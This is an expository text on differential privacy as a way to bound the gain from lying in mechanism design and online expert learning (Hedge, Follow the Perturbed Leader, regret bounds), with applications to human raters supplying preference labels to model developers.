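Binding reports would not be enough without differential privacy. Nissim and colleagues show this with n buyers who each value a good at either 1/n or slightly more than 1. The seller charges 1 if anyone reports the high value, and 1/n otherwise. Suppose 100 buyers all have the high value but report the low one, so each pays 0.01. A buyer who switched to the truth would raise the price to 1 and lose nearly all of their surplus, so nobody switches, even if the seller holds buyers to their reports. Differential privacy prevents any single report from moving the price so sharply.

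### What the lottery costs

A larger λ permits a larger ε, which makes the exponential mechanism more accurate, but it also means that the designer more often picks an outcome at random. Nissim and colleagues balance the two losses. They measure a decision by an average over participants, such as revenue per buyer, and show that the expected shortfall from the best possible decision is at most of order √(ln n / n). If the commitment mechanism draws all N outcomes with equal probability, and one participant can change the average by at most 1/n, their explicit bound is

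6 · √(N / (g · n)) · √(ln(g · n / 2)).

The constants in the bound are large. With 11 possible prices between 0 and 1 and g = 0.1, the bound is not useful until there are about 29,000 buyers. With a million buyers, it allows a loss of 0.21 per buyer, when the most any buyer could pay is 1. The tighter bounds on the gain from lying and on the exponential mechanism's shortfall reduce that figure to about 0.03.

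Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that specialised pricing mechanisms do better still, but theirs has the advantage of covering buyers whose values depend on one another's information. The owners of flats in one building share a fire risk, for example, so what one owner knows affects what insurance is worth to the others. In such cases the guarantee is weaker, because honesty is best only if the other participants are honest too.

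The other application is placing several facilities along a line to minimise the average distance to the nearest one. For a single facility, choosing the median of the reported locations is already exactly truthful and optimal. With three facilities and 11 possible sites, there are 1,331 ways to place them. If the commitment mechanism chooses uniformly among these, the bound on the average extra distance is 2.3 even with a million residents, which is useless on a line of length 1. But the commitment mechanism only has to penalise lies, which it can do by placing facilities at two neighbouring sites, as in the library example. There are ten such pairs, so p rises from 1/1,331 to 1/10 and the bound falls to 0.24.

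If residents can live anywhere on the line, the mechanism no longer guarantees strict honesty. It discourages only reports that are far enough from the truth, a weaker property related to γ-close reporting, and the loss shrinks more slowly, at a rate of ln(n)/n^(1/3).

The general theorem requires finitely many outcomes and types of participant, and the number of outcomes must not grow too fast with the population. This excludes matching problems, where every way of pairing people is a separate outcome. No participant may have a large effect on the designer's objective. This excludes revenue from selling a single item, because if everyone values the item at 0 and one bidder's value changes to 1, the highest possible revenue jumps from 0 to 1. Any two types of participant must also react differently to at least one outcome, and the designer must be able to enforce the reactions it assigns.

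### Results that differ from person to person

A liar suffers only when the lottery selects the commitment mechanism. Joint differential privacy, which Kearns, Pai and colleagues used in work covering cases like the navigation service, can make honesty the better choice in ordinary use. A driver who enters a false destination gets directions to the wrong place and gains very little, because the lie hardly changes anyone else's route.

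Pai and Roth say this approach needs a large game, meaning one in which a participant who changes their action can change anyone else's utility by only a small amount. The results are strongest when that amount is around 1/n. Unlike ordinary differential privacy, this approach also relies on the other participants to be honest and follow their suggestions. Some lies still make almost no difference to the person who tells them. For example, a driver who enters a neighbour's address as the destination will get nearly the same directions.

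### Relying on other people's honesty, or on fines

Added noise sometimes leads the designer to make a worse decision. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, avoid this by relying on uncertainty about the other participants, as economists had done for large populations. They assume that participants' types are drawn independently from a distribution. A deterministic rule is private in their sense if, given that uncertainty, changing one report hardly affects the probabilities of the outcomes. The designer can then always choose the best option.

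Leung and Lui's bound on the gain from lying applies to ordinary plurality voting with several candidates if each candidate can expect at least a fixed share of the votes. It holds even if a constant fraction of voters report arbitrarily and others form groups of size proportional to n^(1/5), where n is the number of voters. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so a hundredfold increase in voters reduces it only by a factor of about 2.5.

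Leung and Lui's definition requires some participants to report truthfully, because those reports supply the randomness. They consider this reasonable because their mechanisms are approximately truthful, so most people should be honest anyway. But Nissim and colleagues' objection is that approximate truthfulness gives people no reason to be honest. The Bayesian version improves the decision but does not answer this objection.

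Leung and Lui's actual remedy for small gains is a system of random checks and fines. If the most that a lie can gain is ε, honesty is best as long as

(share of participants checked) × (fine) ≥ ε.

If 1,000 raters could each gain at most 5 dollars by lying, a designer who checks ten of them at random needs a fine of 500 dollars to deter lying. Approximate truthfulness makes the scheme practical, since larger gains would require more checks or heavier fines. Honest participants pay nothing, and unlike in the lottery, the designer never has to make a random decision. The method suits facts such as income or home address, but Leung and Lui say it does not work for political elections, where preferences are subjective.

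### What a preference learner can use

The same limit applies to a developer who asks raters which of two answers they prefer. The developer can catch careless raters by including comparisons with an obvious answer, which a rater who clicks at random will get wrong about half the time, and can discourage carelessness by linking pay to the results. Neither measure stops a rater from consistently answering as a person with different tastes would, which is the kind of lie that Kleine Buening and colleagues model.

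The commitment mechanism doesn't require checking reports against a fact, but raters must bear the consequences of their own reports. Chen and colleagues describe an example from Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, in which a poll asks which of two magazines is more popular and each respondent receives a copy of the one they voted for. A developer could likewise occasionally draw two versions of a model at random and give each rater, for personal use, the version that their labels favour. Joint differential privacy suggests a similar arrangement, with a shared model that barely depends on any one rater and personal settings that depend on that rater's own labels.

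Both arrangements assume that raters use the model and care about their own copy. A contractor who never uses the product loses nothing by lying. Someone who wants the model to be more cautious for everyone else may not mind if their own copy fits them badly.

Another candidate for the second mechanism is the random ballot. It needs no checks or enforcement, because the rater whose ballot is drawn gets what they requested on it. Nissim and colleagues found that its penalty is too weak. Each rater has only a 1/n chance of being drawn, so the expected penalty for lying is guaranteed to be only about g/n. To keep the possible gain below λ · g/n, the designer must reduce ε to about 2λg/n. With 1,000 raters, λ = 0.1 and g = 0.5, that is 0.0001. At this ε, an option that all 1,000 raters score at 1 is only about 5% more likely to win than one they all score at 0. Adding raters doesn't help, because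 ε has to shrink in proportion.

Chen and colleagues summarise a different approach by David Xiao, which starts with an exactly truthful rule and adds noise in a way that keeps it truthful. Suppose the developer is choosing one setting on a scale, such as how cautious a model should be. The developer counts the reports at each point, adds a random number of fictitious reports at each point, and takes the median of the combined list. With a median, honesty is best whatever the other reports are, even if some are fictitious. A rater who wants 7 can't gain by reporting 10. Xiao's version satisfied (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and Chen and colleagues changed the noise so that δ is zero.

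A preference learner can use Xiao's method without checking anyone's preferences, but only if it can start from an exactly truthful rule. Medians on a scale and votes between two options qualify. With three or more options and unrestricted preferences, few useful rules are truthful, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The method also answers only part of the objection. It guarantees that raters can't gain by lying, but they may not lose anything by it either, so they still have little reason to spend an hour on careful answers.

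### Participants who value privacy

A participant who is nearly indifferent between reports may choose based on some other concern, such as privacy. The outcome still reveals a little about each person, so if honesty gains them almost nothing, even a slight worry about exposure could make lying the better choice. When Xiao included loss of privacy in participants' utilities, measured by how much information the outcome carries about a participant's type, he found that his own mechanism was no longer truthful.

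Chen and colleagues designed mechanisms that avoid the problem. In one of them, voters choose between candidates A and B, and A wins if A's lead in votes is at least as large as a random number centred on zero. If the honest split is 520 to 480 and the noise is set for ε = 0.1, the less popular candidate wins about 7% of the time. Switching one vote changes that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. On average, the noise disappoints fewer than four additional voters, however many people vote.

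An honest vote thus gains very little, but Chen and colleagues show that even a gain this small need not be outweighed by a loss of privacy. They assume that a voter loses little privacy from an outcome that was almost equally likely whichever way that person voted. Under ε-differential privacy, the loss from any outcome is then at most some amount F, which shrinks towards zero with ε. If the random number is held fixed and one voter's switch doesn't change the winner, observers learn the same thing either way, so the voter gains no privacy by lying. If the switch does change the winner, the candidate the voter likes less wins, and the voter's privacy improves by at most 2F. Honesty is therefore best for anyone who values their candidate's victory at 2F or more.

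The benefit of an honest vote and its privacy cost both matter only in the rare case where the vote is decisive. As ε falls, the expected benefit shrinks in proportion to the voter's influence, but the expected privacy cost shrinks faster because F, the privacy cost of a decisive vote, falls too. Suppose a voter values victory at 1 and F is at most 3ε. At ε = 0.1, 2F is at most 0.6, which is less than 1, so the voter is honest. At ε = 0.5, 2F can be as high as 3, so honesty is no longer guaranteed.

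The argument assumes that the organiser keeps the vote count secret, since publishing the exact tally would reveal more than the winner's name. Voters who don't care who wins may still lie to protect their privacy. Chen and colleagues also assume that participants trust whoever runs the mechanism, so the result doesn't cover a rater who worries about what the developer's staff will read in the labels. It also doesn't cover discomfort about what an answer implies for the rater's self-image. Nissim and colleagues' lottery offers less privacy than either of these noisy rules, because the reactions it assigns can expose the reports. For example, anyone who sees which library a resident has to use learns something about the address they gave.

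### A small taste for honesty

The simplest reply to the objection is that most people would rather not lie. Leung and Lui expect participants in an approximately truthful mechanism to be honest because telling the truth is simple, while working out a profitable lie takes effort and lying can be psychologically distressing. Suppose lying is as bad for a participant as losing some share of the difference in value between their best and worst outcomes. Honesty is then strictly best whenever that share exceeds tanh(ε/2), which is 5% at ε = 0.1. In the example with 100 buyers, the lie gains at most about 0.006, whatever the others report. If the higher price is one dollar, a buyer who would give up one cent to avoid lying will report honestly.

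When ε is small, a weak preference for honesty is therefore enough to make someone truthful, but a small ε does not create that preference. Weak motives such as boredom or a wish to please an employer can likewise be enough to make someone misreport. The argument that people will be truthful because it is simpler is also weaker than it looks, since a buyer in the pricing example can find the best lie without calculation, and clicking at random is easier than forming an honest opinion.

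Leung and Lui give no data on how much people dislike lying, but experimenters have measured something close to it. In a common design, a person rolls a die in private and is paid more for reporting a higher number. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this general type in 2019 and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This is good evidence that many people dislike misreporting a plain fact, even when nobody can catch them, but weaker evidence about raters, who report opinions and may not regard exaggeration as lying. Raters who would never misreport a die roll may also skim a long answer without feeling dishonest, so a developer who relies on their honesty probably still has to check and pay for their attention.

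## Online learning algorithms that are already differentially private

The mechanisms described so far make a single decision, and their designers add randomness to limit how much someone can gain by lying. Many algorithms that learn from experts over many rounds already choose at random, because a learner with predictable choices can do very badly. Two standard ones, Hedge and Follow the Perturbed Leader, are the same procedures that privacy researchers use to choose from a list.

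### Hedge

In each round, every expert receives a score between 0 and 1, which is 1 minus the expert's loss. Let S_i be expert i's total score so far. Hedge picks expert i with probability proportional to

exp(η · S_i).

The step size η is positive, and a larger η makes the learner react more strongly to past scores. The learner's formula is the exponential mechanism's, exp(ε · q(x, r) / (2Δ)), with the running total S_i as the score q. One round can change a total by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and ε = 2η.

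The earlier privacy proof therefore applies. Changing all the scores of one past round changes each weight exp(η · S_i) and the sum of the weights by a factor of at most e^η, so each selection probability in a later round changes by a factor of at most e^(2η). An unlikely expert's probability changes by nearly this factor when its score rises from 0 to 1 and all the other experts' scores fall from 1 to 0.

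A single expert has less influence, because a false forecast changes only that expert's own score. Let w be the expert's weight and W the combined weight of the others. Hedge selects the expert with probability w/(w + W). If the false forecast multiplies w by e^η, the denominator also grows, so the probability rises by a factor of less than e^η. The other experts' probabilities change only because the denominator changes, so they change by a factor of at most e^η. In any one later round, Hedge is therefore η-differentially private for an expert who changes one of their own scores, and 2η-differentially private for a rater who scores all N options in one round.

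The same factors limit how much the odds of any event can change, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Differential privacy alone doesn't guarantee this limit on the odds. If the odds change by a factor of at most e^a, the probability changes by at most tanh(a/4). An expert can therefore raise their own chance of selection in a later round by at most tanh(η/4), or about η/4. A rater whose utility runs from 0 to 1 can gain at most tanh(η/2), or about η/2.

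These limits apply to each later round separately. Protecting the whole sequence of choices is a stricter requirement and can increase regret. The limits also do not cover the current round. If the learner follows an expert 60% of the time, that expert's forecast is the learner's prediction 60% of the time, however small η is.

### Follow the Perturbed Leader

James Hannan proposed another way to randomise in the 1950s, and Kalai and Vempala simplified and extended it in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (2005). In each round, the learner adds independent random noise to every expert's total and picks the expert with the highest noisy total. One of Kalai and Vempala's versions uses Laplace noise. Privacy researchers call this procedure "report noisy max" because it reports only which noisy total is highest.

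Suppose the Laplace noise has scale 1/η, so that its density at z is proportional to exp(−η|z|). If a threshold moves by a distance d, the probability that the noise exceeds it changes by a factor of at most e^(ηd). The privacy parameter follows in three steps:

1. Hold the noise of every expert except i fixed. Expert i wins if their own noise exceeds a threshold, which is the highest noisy total among the others minus S_i.
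2. If someone changes one round's scores, the highest total among the others moves by at most 1, and so does S_i. The threshold therefore moves by at most 2, and expert i's chance of winning changes by a factor of at most e^(2η).
3. This is true whatever noise the other experts receive, so it is also true on average.

An expert who changes only their own score moves the threshold by at most 1, which gives a factor of e^η. Both limits are the same as for Hedge. In terms of the noise scale b, the exponent is at most 2/b when a whole round changes and 1/b when one expert's score changes.

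Lecture slides by Pitassi and Zemel (2019) give a limit of 1/b, rather than 2/b, for finding the most popular page on a social network. The slides compare the result with and without one person. Adding a person can only raise the counts, so the difference between two pages' counts changes by at most 1. Replacing a round's scores, however, can raise one expert's total and lower another's, so the difference between their totals can change by 2.

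Reporting only the winner of a vote requires much less noise than publishing every total. Adam Smith's *Lecture 6* (2023), from a course on privacy and machine learning, gives the example of an election in which voters may approve any number of 100 candidates. At ε = 0.5, publishing every count would require noise of about 200 votes on each. The exponential mechanism, which reveals only the candidate it selects, has a 99% chance of choosing one within 37 votes of the top.

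Kalai and Vempala's original proof compares whole lists of noisy totals. It shows that adding a round's losses to the totals changes the learner's expected loss in that round by a factor of at most e^(ηA), where A is the largest possible sum of all the experts' losses in a round. This is essentially the inequality that defines differential privacy, and it was published a year before that definition. But A can be as large as N, the number of experts. With ten experts and η = 0.043, the factor is 1.54, whereas an argument that tracks only the winning expert gives 1.04.

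### The noise that reproduces Hedge

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/η, Follow the Perturbed Leader selects each expert with the same probability as Hedge. Smith leaves the proof as an exercise and notes that machine-learning researchers call the result the "Gumbel max trick". Chunyang Xiao (2015) also showed that the two algorithms are identical for one kind of noise.

Gumbel noise Z with this scale is below z with probability exp(−e^(−ηz)), so exp(−ηZ) has the distribution of a waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of one per minute. Multiplying it by exp(−η · S_i) gives a waiting time with a rate of exp(η · S_i), which is expert i's weight in Hedge. The expert with the highest noisy total has the shortest waiting time. Since the waiting times are independent, the probability that expert i's is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of the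 rates, which is the probability that Hedge picks expert i.

Other noise distributions give different probabilities. The table shows how often a learner with two experts picks the one who is behind.

| Lead of the better expert | Gumbel (Hedge) | Laplace | Exponential | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5/η | 37.8% | 37.9% | 30.3% | 12.5% |
| 1/η | 26.9% | 27.6% | 18.4% | 0% |
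| 3/η | 4.7% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 0% |

The noise in the exponential column is never negative and averages 1/η. The first three distributions all give ε = 2η, so exponential noise picks the better expert more often for the same privacy guarantee. Kalai and Vempala used exponential noise in the simplest version of their algorithm. According to *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021), this noise reproduces permute-and-flip, a newer privacy mechanism that goes through the options in random order and accepts each with a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the best.

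The uniform column uses noise spread evenly between 0 and 1/η, which is closest to Hannan's original algorithm. An expert who trails by more than 1/η has no chance of being picked, and a small improvement in their score can make that chance positive, so the algorithm is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. The total variation distance is still small because, as Kalai and Vempala show, the possible noisy totals before and after a change overlap almost completely. For a change in one expert's own score, the distance is at most η. This bound is enough to keep the gain from lying small for an expert who wants to be picked in a particular later round.

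The learner also needs fresh noise in every round if participants can watch its choices. Kalai and Vempala point out that drawing the noise once and reusing it gives the same expected loss against an oblivious adversary. But an adaptive adversary could infer the noise from the learner's earlier choices, and an expert could do the same to learn when a small misreport would change the learner's choice.

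### Why low regret and stability go together

Kalai and Vempala's regret proof begins with an imaginary learner who sees each round's scores before choosing and picks the expert with the highest total including that round. This learner's regret is never positive, by induction. Suppose its total after t rounds is at least as high as every expert's. In round t + 1 it picks the expert who leads after that round, so both totals grow by the same amount. The learner's total is therefore still at least as high as the leader's, and so at least as high as every expert's.

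A real learner doesn't know the current round's scores, and it uses noise or regularisation (a penalty for concentrating on a few experts). Its regret is therefore at most the sum of two terms, distortion and movement. Distortion is the loss that even the imaginary learner, which knows the current scores, would incur because the noise or penalty sometimes favours a worse expert. Movement is the real learner's loss from choosing one round behind. In *The Price of Differential Privacy for Online Learning*, Agarwal and Singh (2017) call distortion the bias term and movement the stability term.

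The movement term is small if one more round of scores hardly changes the selection probabilities. Someone designing an algorithm for low regret therefore has good reason to limit the influence of each round, even if they have no interest in privacy or honesty, and this also limits the influence of a round that contains a lie.

A learner that must pick a single expert needs some randomness to guarantee low regret. Kalai and Vempala describe an adversary who predicts a deterministic learner's choice and assigns a loss of 1 to that expert alone. Over T rounds, the learner loses T, while the losses of all N experts sum to T, so the best expert loses at most T/N. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret is at least 9,000. But low regret doesn't require differential privacy in the strict sense, since a learner that uses uniform noise can also have low regret.

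For Hedge, both terms have simple bounds. Huang and Kannan's lemma, with ε = 2η, implies that Hedge maximises

expected total score + entropy/η.

This makes it a form of Follow the Regularized Leader, with a penalty for low entropy. Entropy is at most ln N, so the distortion is at most ln(N)/η.

To bound the movement, imagine that a round's scores count gradually, from not at all to fully. Hedge's expected score in that round then rises at a rate of η times the variance of the scores across experts, weighted by their selection probabilities. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. A learner who kept adjusting as the scores came in would therefore be ahead of the real one by at most η/4 at the end of the round, and by at most η/8 on average over it. The earlier argument about the imaginary learner also works for very small slices of a round, so this gradual learner's regret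 is at most ln(N)/η. The real learner's regret is then at most

ln(N)/η + ηT/8.

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. That happens at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives a bound of √(T ln N / 2).

The analysis of Follow the Perturbed Leader has the same two terms, distortion and movement. With exponential noise, the largest of N noise values averages at most (1 + ln N)/η. The best expert receives 1/η of noise on average, so the distortion is again at most ln(N)/η. Kalai and Vempala bound the movement term using the fact that the exponential distribution is memoryless. Given that an expert's noise is large enough for it to lead, the noise exceeds the required amount by more than c with probability e^(−ηc), whatever that amount is. A loss of c therefore ends the expert's lead with probability at most ηc. Over the whole run, the movement term is at most η times the learner's total loss.

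### One-step differential stability

Kalai and Vempala's analysis depended on a particular noise distribution. *Online Learning via the Differential Privacy Lens* (Abernethy, Jung and colleagues, 2017) turned the same idea into a general method. An algorithm has one-step differential stability at level ε if, after any sequence of losses, one more round lowers the probability that its choice falls in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε. A looser version allows an additive slack of δ.

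Every ε-differentially private algorithm has this property, because leaving out a round has the same effect as a round in which all losses are 0. The property is generally weaker than differential privacy, since it covers only the latest round and only one direction of change. Hedge is one-step stable at level η because adding a round moves all the weights in the same direction. Replacing a round amounts to removing one and adding another, so Hedge's differential privacy level is 2η.

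The main lemma of Abernethy and colleagues converts stability into a regret bound. Stability implies that the real learner's expected loss in each round is at most e^ε times the loss of the imaginary learner who already knows that round's losses. Let L* be the total loss of the best expert in hindsight, and R⁺ the imaginary learner's regret. Adding up the rounds and subtracting L* gives

regret ≤ (e^ε − 1) · L* + e^ε · R⁺.

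The first term accounts for movement, and the second is slightly more than the distortion. This bound has L* where the earlier one had T, so it is much tighter when some expert is nearly always right. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.043, the earlier bound is 107. If the best expert loses only 500 in total, the new bound is about 78, and it remains the tighter of the two as long as L* is below about 1,170.

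Abernethy and colleagues used the lemma to show that Follow the Perturbed Leader achieves the best possible regret of this type, on the order of √(L* ln N) + ln N, with noise from the Gamma, Gumbel, Fréchet, Weibull or Pareto families. Earlier results of this kind depended on specific noise distributions, such as the exponential.

Gaussian noise, which is not among the five, gives a guarantee only with a positive δ. Its tails are so thin that a one-point gain can multiply the chance of winning by an arbitrarily large factor for an expert who is far behind. If no loss exceeds B, a positive δ adds at most δBT to the regret. Abernethy and colleagues set δ to 1/(BT) in one of their Gaussian algorithms, so the extra regret is at most 1.

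That algorithm solves a different problem, in which the learner picks a point, such as a list of model parameters, instead of an expert. Kifer, Smith and Thakurta had designed a method for private model training that adds a random linear term to the total loss before minimising it. Abernethy and colleagues ran this method again in every round. An existing privacy theorem bounded the movement, so they only had to work out the distortion. Their bound grows with the number of parameters, and they left open whether any perturbation method can avoid this.

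Conversely, some private algorithms can serve as no-regret learners. In *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy*, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) show this for all private algorithms that randomly perturb each candidate's error and return the candidate with the lowest perturbed error, as the exponential mechanism does. The regret depends on the size of the perturbations. Known limits on fast online learners therefore also apply to fast private algorithms of this type. Privacy alone doesn't produce low regret, though. A learner that ignores all scores has no movement and perfect privacy, but its distortion can be nearly as large as T.

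Lower regret and greater stability can also conflict. A learner who expects the best expert to lose only 100 in total would set η to about √(ln N / L*), which is 0.15 for ten experts. This lowers regret to well below 107, but gives each report about 3.5 times as much influence as at η = 0.043.

### Ten experts over 10,000 rounds

For N = 10 and T = 10,000, the tuned step size is √(8 × 2.303 / 10,000), or about 0.043. The regret bound is about 107, with distortion and movement contributing about 54 each. On average, the learner loses at most 0.011 more per round than the best expert.

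At this step size, changing the scores in one round changes any selection probability in a later round by a factor of at most e^0.086, or 1.09. An expert who raises their own score in one round from 0 to 1 can raise their chance of selection from 10% to 10.4%. The largest possible increase is 1.07 percentage points, for an expert whose chance is near 50%. A rater who scores ten versions of a model in one round can gain at most 0.021 in expected utility in any one later round.

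| η | Largest factor from one round's scores, e^(2η) | Most an expert can add to their own chance (percentage points) | Distortion | Movement | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 1.187 | 2.15 | 27 | 107 | 134 |
| 0.043 | 1.090 | 1.07 | 54 | 54 | 107 |
| 0.021 | 1.044 | 0.54 | 107 | 27 | 134 |
| 0.011 | 1.022 | 0.27 | 215 | 13 | 228 |
| 0.0043 | 1.009 | 0.11 | 537 | 5 | 542 |

Halving the tuned η halves each report's influence and raises the regret bound by only 25%, because a decrease in movement partly offsets the increase in distortion. Each further halving raises the bound by a larger percentage, and nearly doubles it once distortion dominates. Doubling the tuned η also raises the bound by 25% but doubles each report's influence, so a designer who cares about honesty has no reason to go above the tuned value.

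The tuned η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a learner who expects a long run limits each report's influence more tightly with no loss of performance. The tuned value is 0.0043 for a million rounds and 0.43 for 100 rounds. At 0.43, one round's scores can multiply an unlikely expert's chance of selection by almost 2.4. An expert could add up to 10.7 percentage points to their own chance by changing one score, which would make lying worthwhile in many competitions.

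### Algorithms that fail the test

All of this assumes that the learner sees every expert's score in every round. A developer who shows each user one version of a model, and learns only from that user's rating, has much less information, a setting called bandit feedback. The standard fix is to divide each observed loss by the probability of making that choice, which keeps the estimated totals correct on average. But a loss of 1 for a version shown 1% of the time then counts as 100. At η = 0.043, a single rating can change that version's odds of selection in a later round by a factor of e^4.3, or about 73.

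Abernethy and colleagues deal with this by defining stricter kinds of stability, which let a loss of a given size change unlikely choices less. The log barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as any option's probability approaches zero, meets the strictest version. With this penalty, a loss of 1 lowers the chosen option's probability in the next round by a factor of at most 1 + ε, however unlikely that option was. The choice of penalty therefore matters much more for stability when the learner has bandit feedback than when it sees every score.

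Follow the Leader, which picks the expert with the highest total score and adds no noise, is the clearest example of an algorithm that is not differentially private. Suppose experts A and B both have 600 points after 1,000 rounds, and the learner breaks ties in A's favour. If B's latest forecast had scored 0.81 instead of 0.80, the learner would pick B. This 0.01 difference changes B's chance of selection from 0 to 1, so the total variation distance is 1 and the algorithm is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. Breaking ties with a coin toss helps little, because B's chance would still jump from 50% to 100%. Under Hedge with η = 0.043, the same change in score would raise B's chance from 50% to 50.01%.

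The same instability causes high regret. In an example from Kalai and Vempala, two experts have losses of 0 and 0.5 in the first round. After that, one expert loses 1 and the other loses 0, and they swap each round so that the current leader always loses 1 next. Over 10,000 rounds, Follow the Leader loses about 10,000 and each expert loses about 5,000. The algorithm has no distortion, and its regret of about 5,000 comes entirely from movement. Hedge with η = 0.043 would have a regret of at most 70.

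Kalai and Vempala add that noise is necessary only for sequences in which the leader changes often. When one expert is clearly ahead, Follow the Leader does well without noise, and no single report can change its choice. But experts who can see the totals know when they are nearly tied, so they know when a slightly dishonest forecast could get them chosen in the next round.

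## What it costs in regret to limit a report's effect over the whole run

Hedge keeps every score in its running totals, so a report from round one affects the selection probabilities in every later round. In the example with ten experts, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.043, an expert who raises one of their scores from 0 to 1 can add at most η/4, or 1.07 percentage points, to their chance of selection in any later round. Over the whole run, they can gain at most ηT/4, or about 107 extra selections. The regret bound for the run is also about 107, because both quantities equal √(T ln N / 2) at the tuned step size.

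Only an expert whose chance stays near 50% could gain that much. If all ten experts received equal scores in every later round, the same change would raise the expert's chance from 10% to 10.4%, a gain of about 39 selections. An expert who already had a 99% chance would gain about four.

In a longer run, a report causes a smaller shift in each round but affects more rounds. Over a million rounds, the tuned η is ten times smaller, but the maximum number of selections one report can add is ten times larger, about 1,070.

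### When payoffs add up and nobody reacts

Adding up the rounds like this is valid if the participant's payoff is a sum over rounds and nobody's later reports depend on what the learner has chosen. By linearity of expectation, the expected number of selections is then the sum of the selection probabilities, even if choices in different rounds are dependent, so the designer only needs a limit on each round's probabilities. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) relies on the same additivity. An algorithm keeps all forward-looking experts honest if and only if it does so for every expert who cares about only a single future round.

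An impatient expert can gain less in total. If the expert values each round 1% less than the one before, the most they can gain is worth about one immediate selection.

Suppose the designer wants no single score to add more than G selections. That requires η ≤ 4G/T, and the distortion term of the regret bound, ln(N)/η, is then at least

T ln(N) / (4G).

Including the movement term, the regret bound is T ln(N)/(4G) + G/2. A cap of 50 selections raises the bound from 107 to 140, a cap of 10 raises it to 581, and a cap of one raises it to 5,757, more than half the number of rounds. If the cap G stays fixed as T grows, the bound grows in proportion to T, so the guaranteed regret per round no longer falls towards zero.

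This limit comes from Hedge's regret bound and doesn't prove that better results are impossible. Hedge may do much better than its bound on ordinary data, and some other algorithm might offer a better trade-off. Restarting Hedge every B rounds, so that each report affects only its own block, does not improve the bound. With the same cap G, the bound becomes T ln(N)/(4G) + GT/(2B), which is lowest when B = T and there are no restarts.

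### When other people react

Small shifts can grow if other people respond to the learner's choices. Suppose the ten experts are versions of a model, and version A has a chance of selection near 50%. One rater's early report raises that chance by 1.07 points in every round. After 5,000 rounds the developer will have used A about 2,527 times with the report and about 2,473 times without it, give or take 35. Suppose also that the other raters treat frequent use as a sign of quality. From then on, they give A top marks if it was used in more than half of those rounds and the lowest marks otherwise. The early report raises the chance that A gets top marks from 22% to 78%. The report then adds about 2,800 selections over the whole run, compared with 107 if the other raters didn't respond to use.

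Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, study a seller who sets each day's price from past bids. A bid affects later prices, and strategic bidders see those prices before choosing their later bids. They warn against overlooking these reactions. An algorithm like Hedge is insensitive to any one bid if later bids are fixed, but this doesn't show that a bidder can't gain much in later rounds by lying, because the lie can also change the later bids.

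The designer therefore needs a guarantee for the whole sequence of choices that holds even when later reports depend on earlier choices. *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) states differential privacy in this form. Let D be the total variation distance between the distributions of the sequence under a true report and under a false one. A participant whose total payoff lies between 0 and T can then gain at most D · T from one false report, whatever rule the other participants use to react to earlier choices.

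Guarantees for single rounds add up to a much weaker guarantee for the whole run. If two runs differ only in one early report, then as long as the learner's choices have matched, everyone else has seen the same things and submits the same reports. The data therefore still differ only in that one report, and each new choice reveals a little more about it.

Simply adding up the values of ε, at 0.043 per round, gives a total of 429 over 10,000 rounds, which limits nothing. Advanced composition, a theorem by Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan, takes account of the fact that evidence from different rounds partly cancels. If each round has a small privacy parameter ε₀, the total is about

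ε₀ · √(2T ln(1/δ)) + T · ε₀²/2.

With δ at one in a million, this is 32, still far too large to be useful.

For Hedge, the KL divergence gives a sharper result. A change in one expert's own score adds at most η²/8 to the divergence per round, or η²T/8 in total. At the tuned step size, this total bound equals ln N, however long the run is. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance D to η√T/4. The table compares the two cases for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. Pinsker's inequality gives a value above 1 for the first row, so the figure there comes from the related Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

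| η | Most selections one score can add if nobody reacts | Limit on D for the whole run | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.043 | 107 | 0.95 | 107 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.50 | 140 |
| 0.004 | 10 | 0.10 | 581 |
| 0.002 | 5 | 0.05 | 1,154 |
| 0.0004 | 1 | 0.01 | 5,757 |

Even D = 0.05 allows a gain of up to 500 selections if the population reacts in the worst possible way. Real populations probably react much more mildly, but the designer can't assume this without knowing something about how they react.

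### Penalties instead of a stricter guarantee

*Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) instead keeps the weaker per-round guarantee and makes agents worse off if they lie. In each round, its mechanism follows Hedge with probability 1 − λ and otherwise uses a commitment mechanism of the kind Nissim and colleagues proposed for single decisions.

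Their proof works backwards from the last round, where a lie can't influence any later choice, so the penalty makes honesty best. In the round before, a lie can influence only one later choice, in which everyone will be honest, and the penalty outweighs the small gain from influencing it. The same argument applies to each earlier round. Because the others tell the truth whatever they have seen, a lie doesn't change their later reports, and the problem of growing shifts doesn't arise. The guarantee is weaker, though, since honesty is best only for someone who expects everyone else to be honest.

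The regret depends on how far ahead participants look. Let α be the number of future rounds that matter to a participant, after discounting. If α grows no faster than T^h, for some h below 1, the regret over T rounds is on the order of T^((1+h)/2). The constants are large. If α is 100 and the penalty for a lie is at least 0.1, then under the settings Huh and Kandasamy recommend, every round uses the commitment mechanism unless there are more than 2.56 million rounds.

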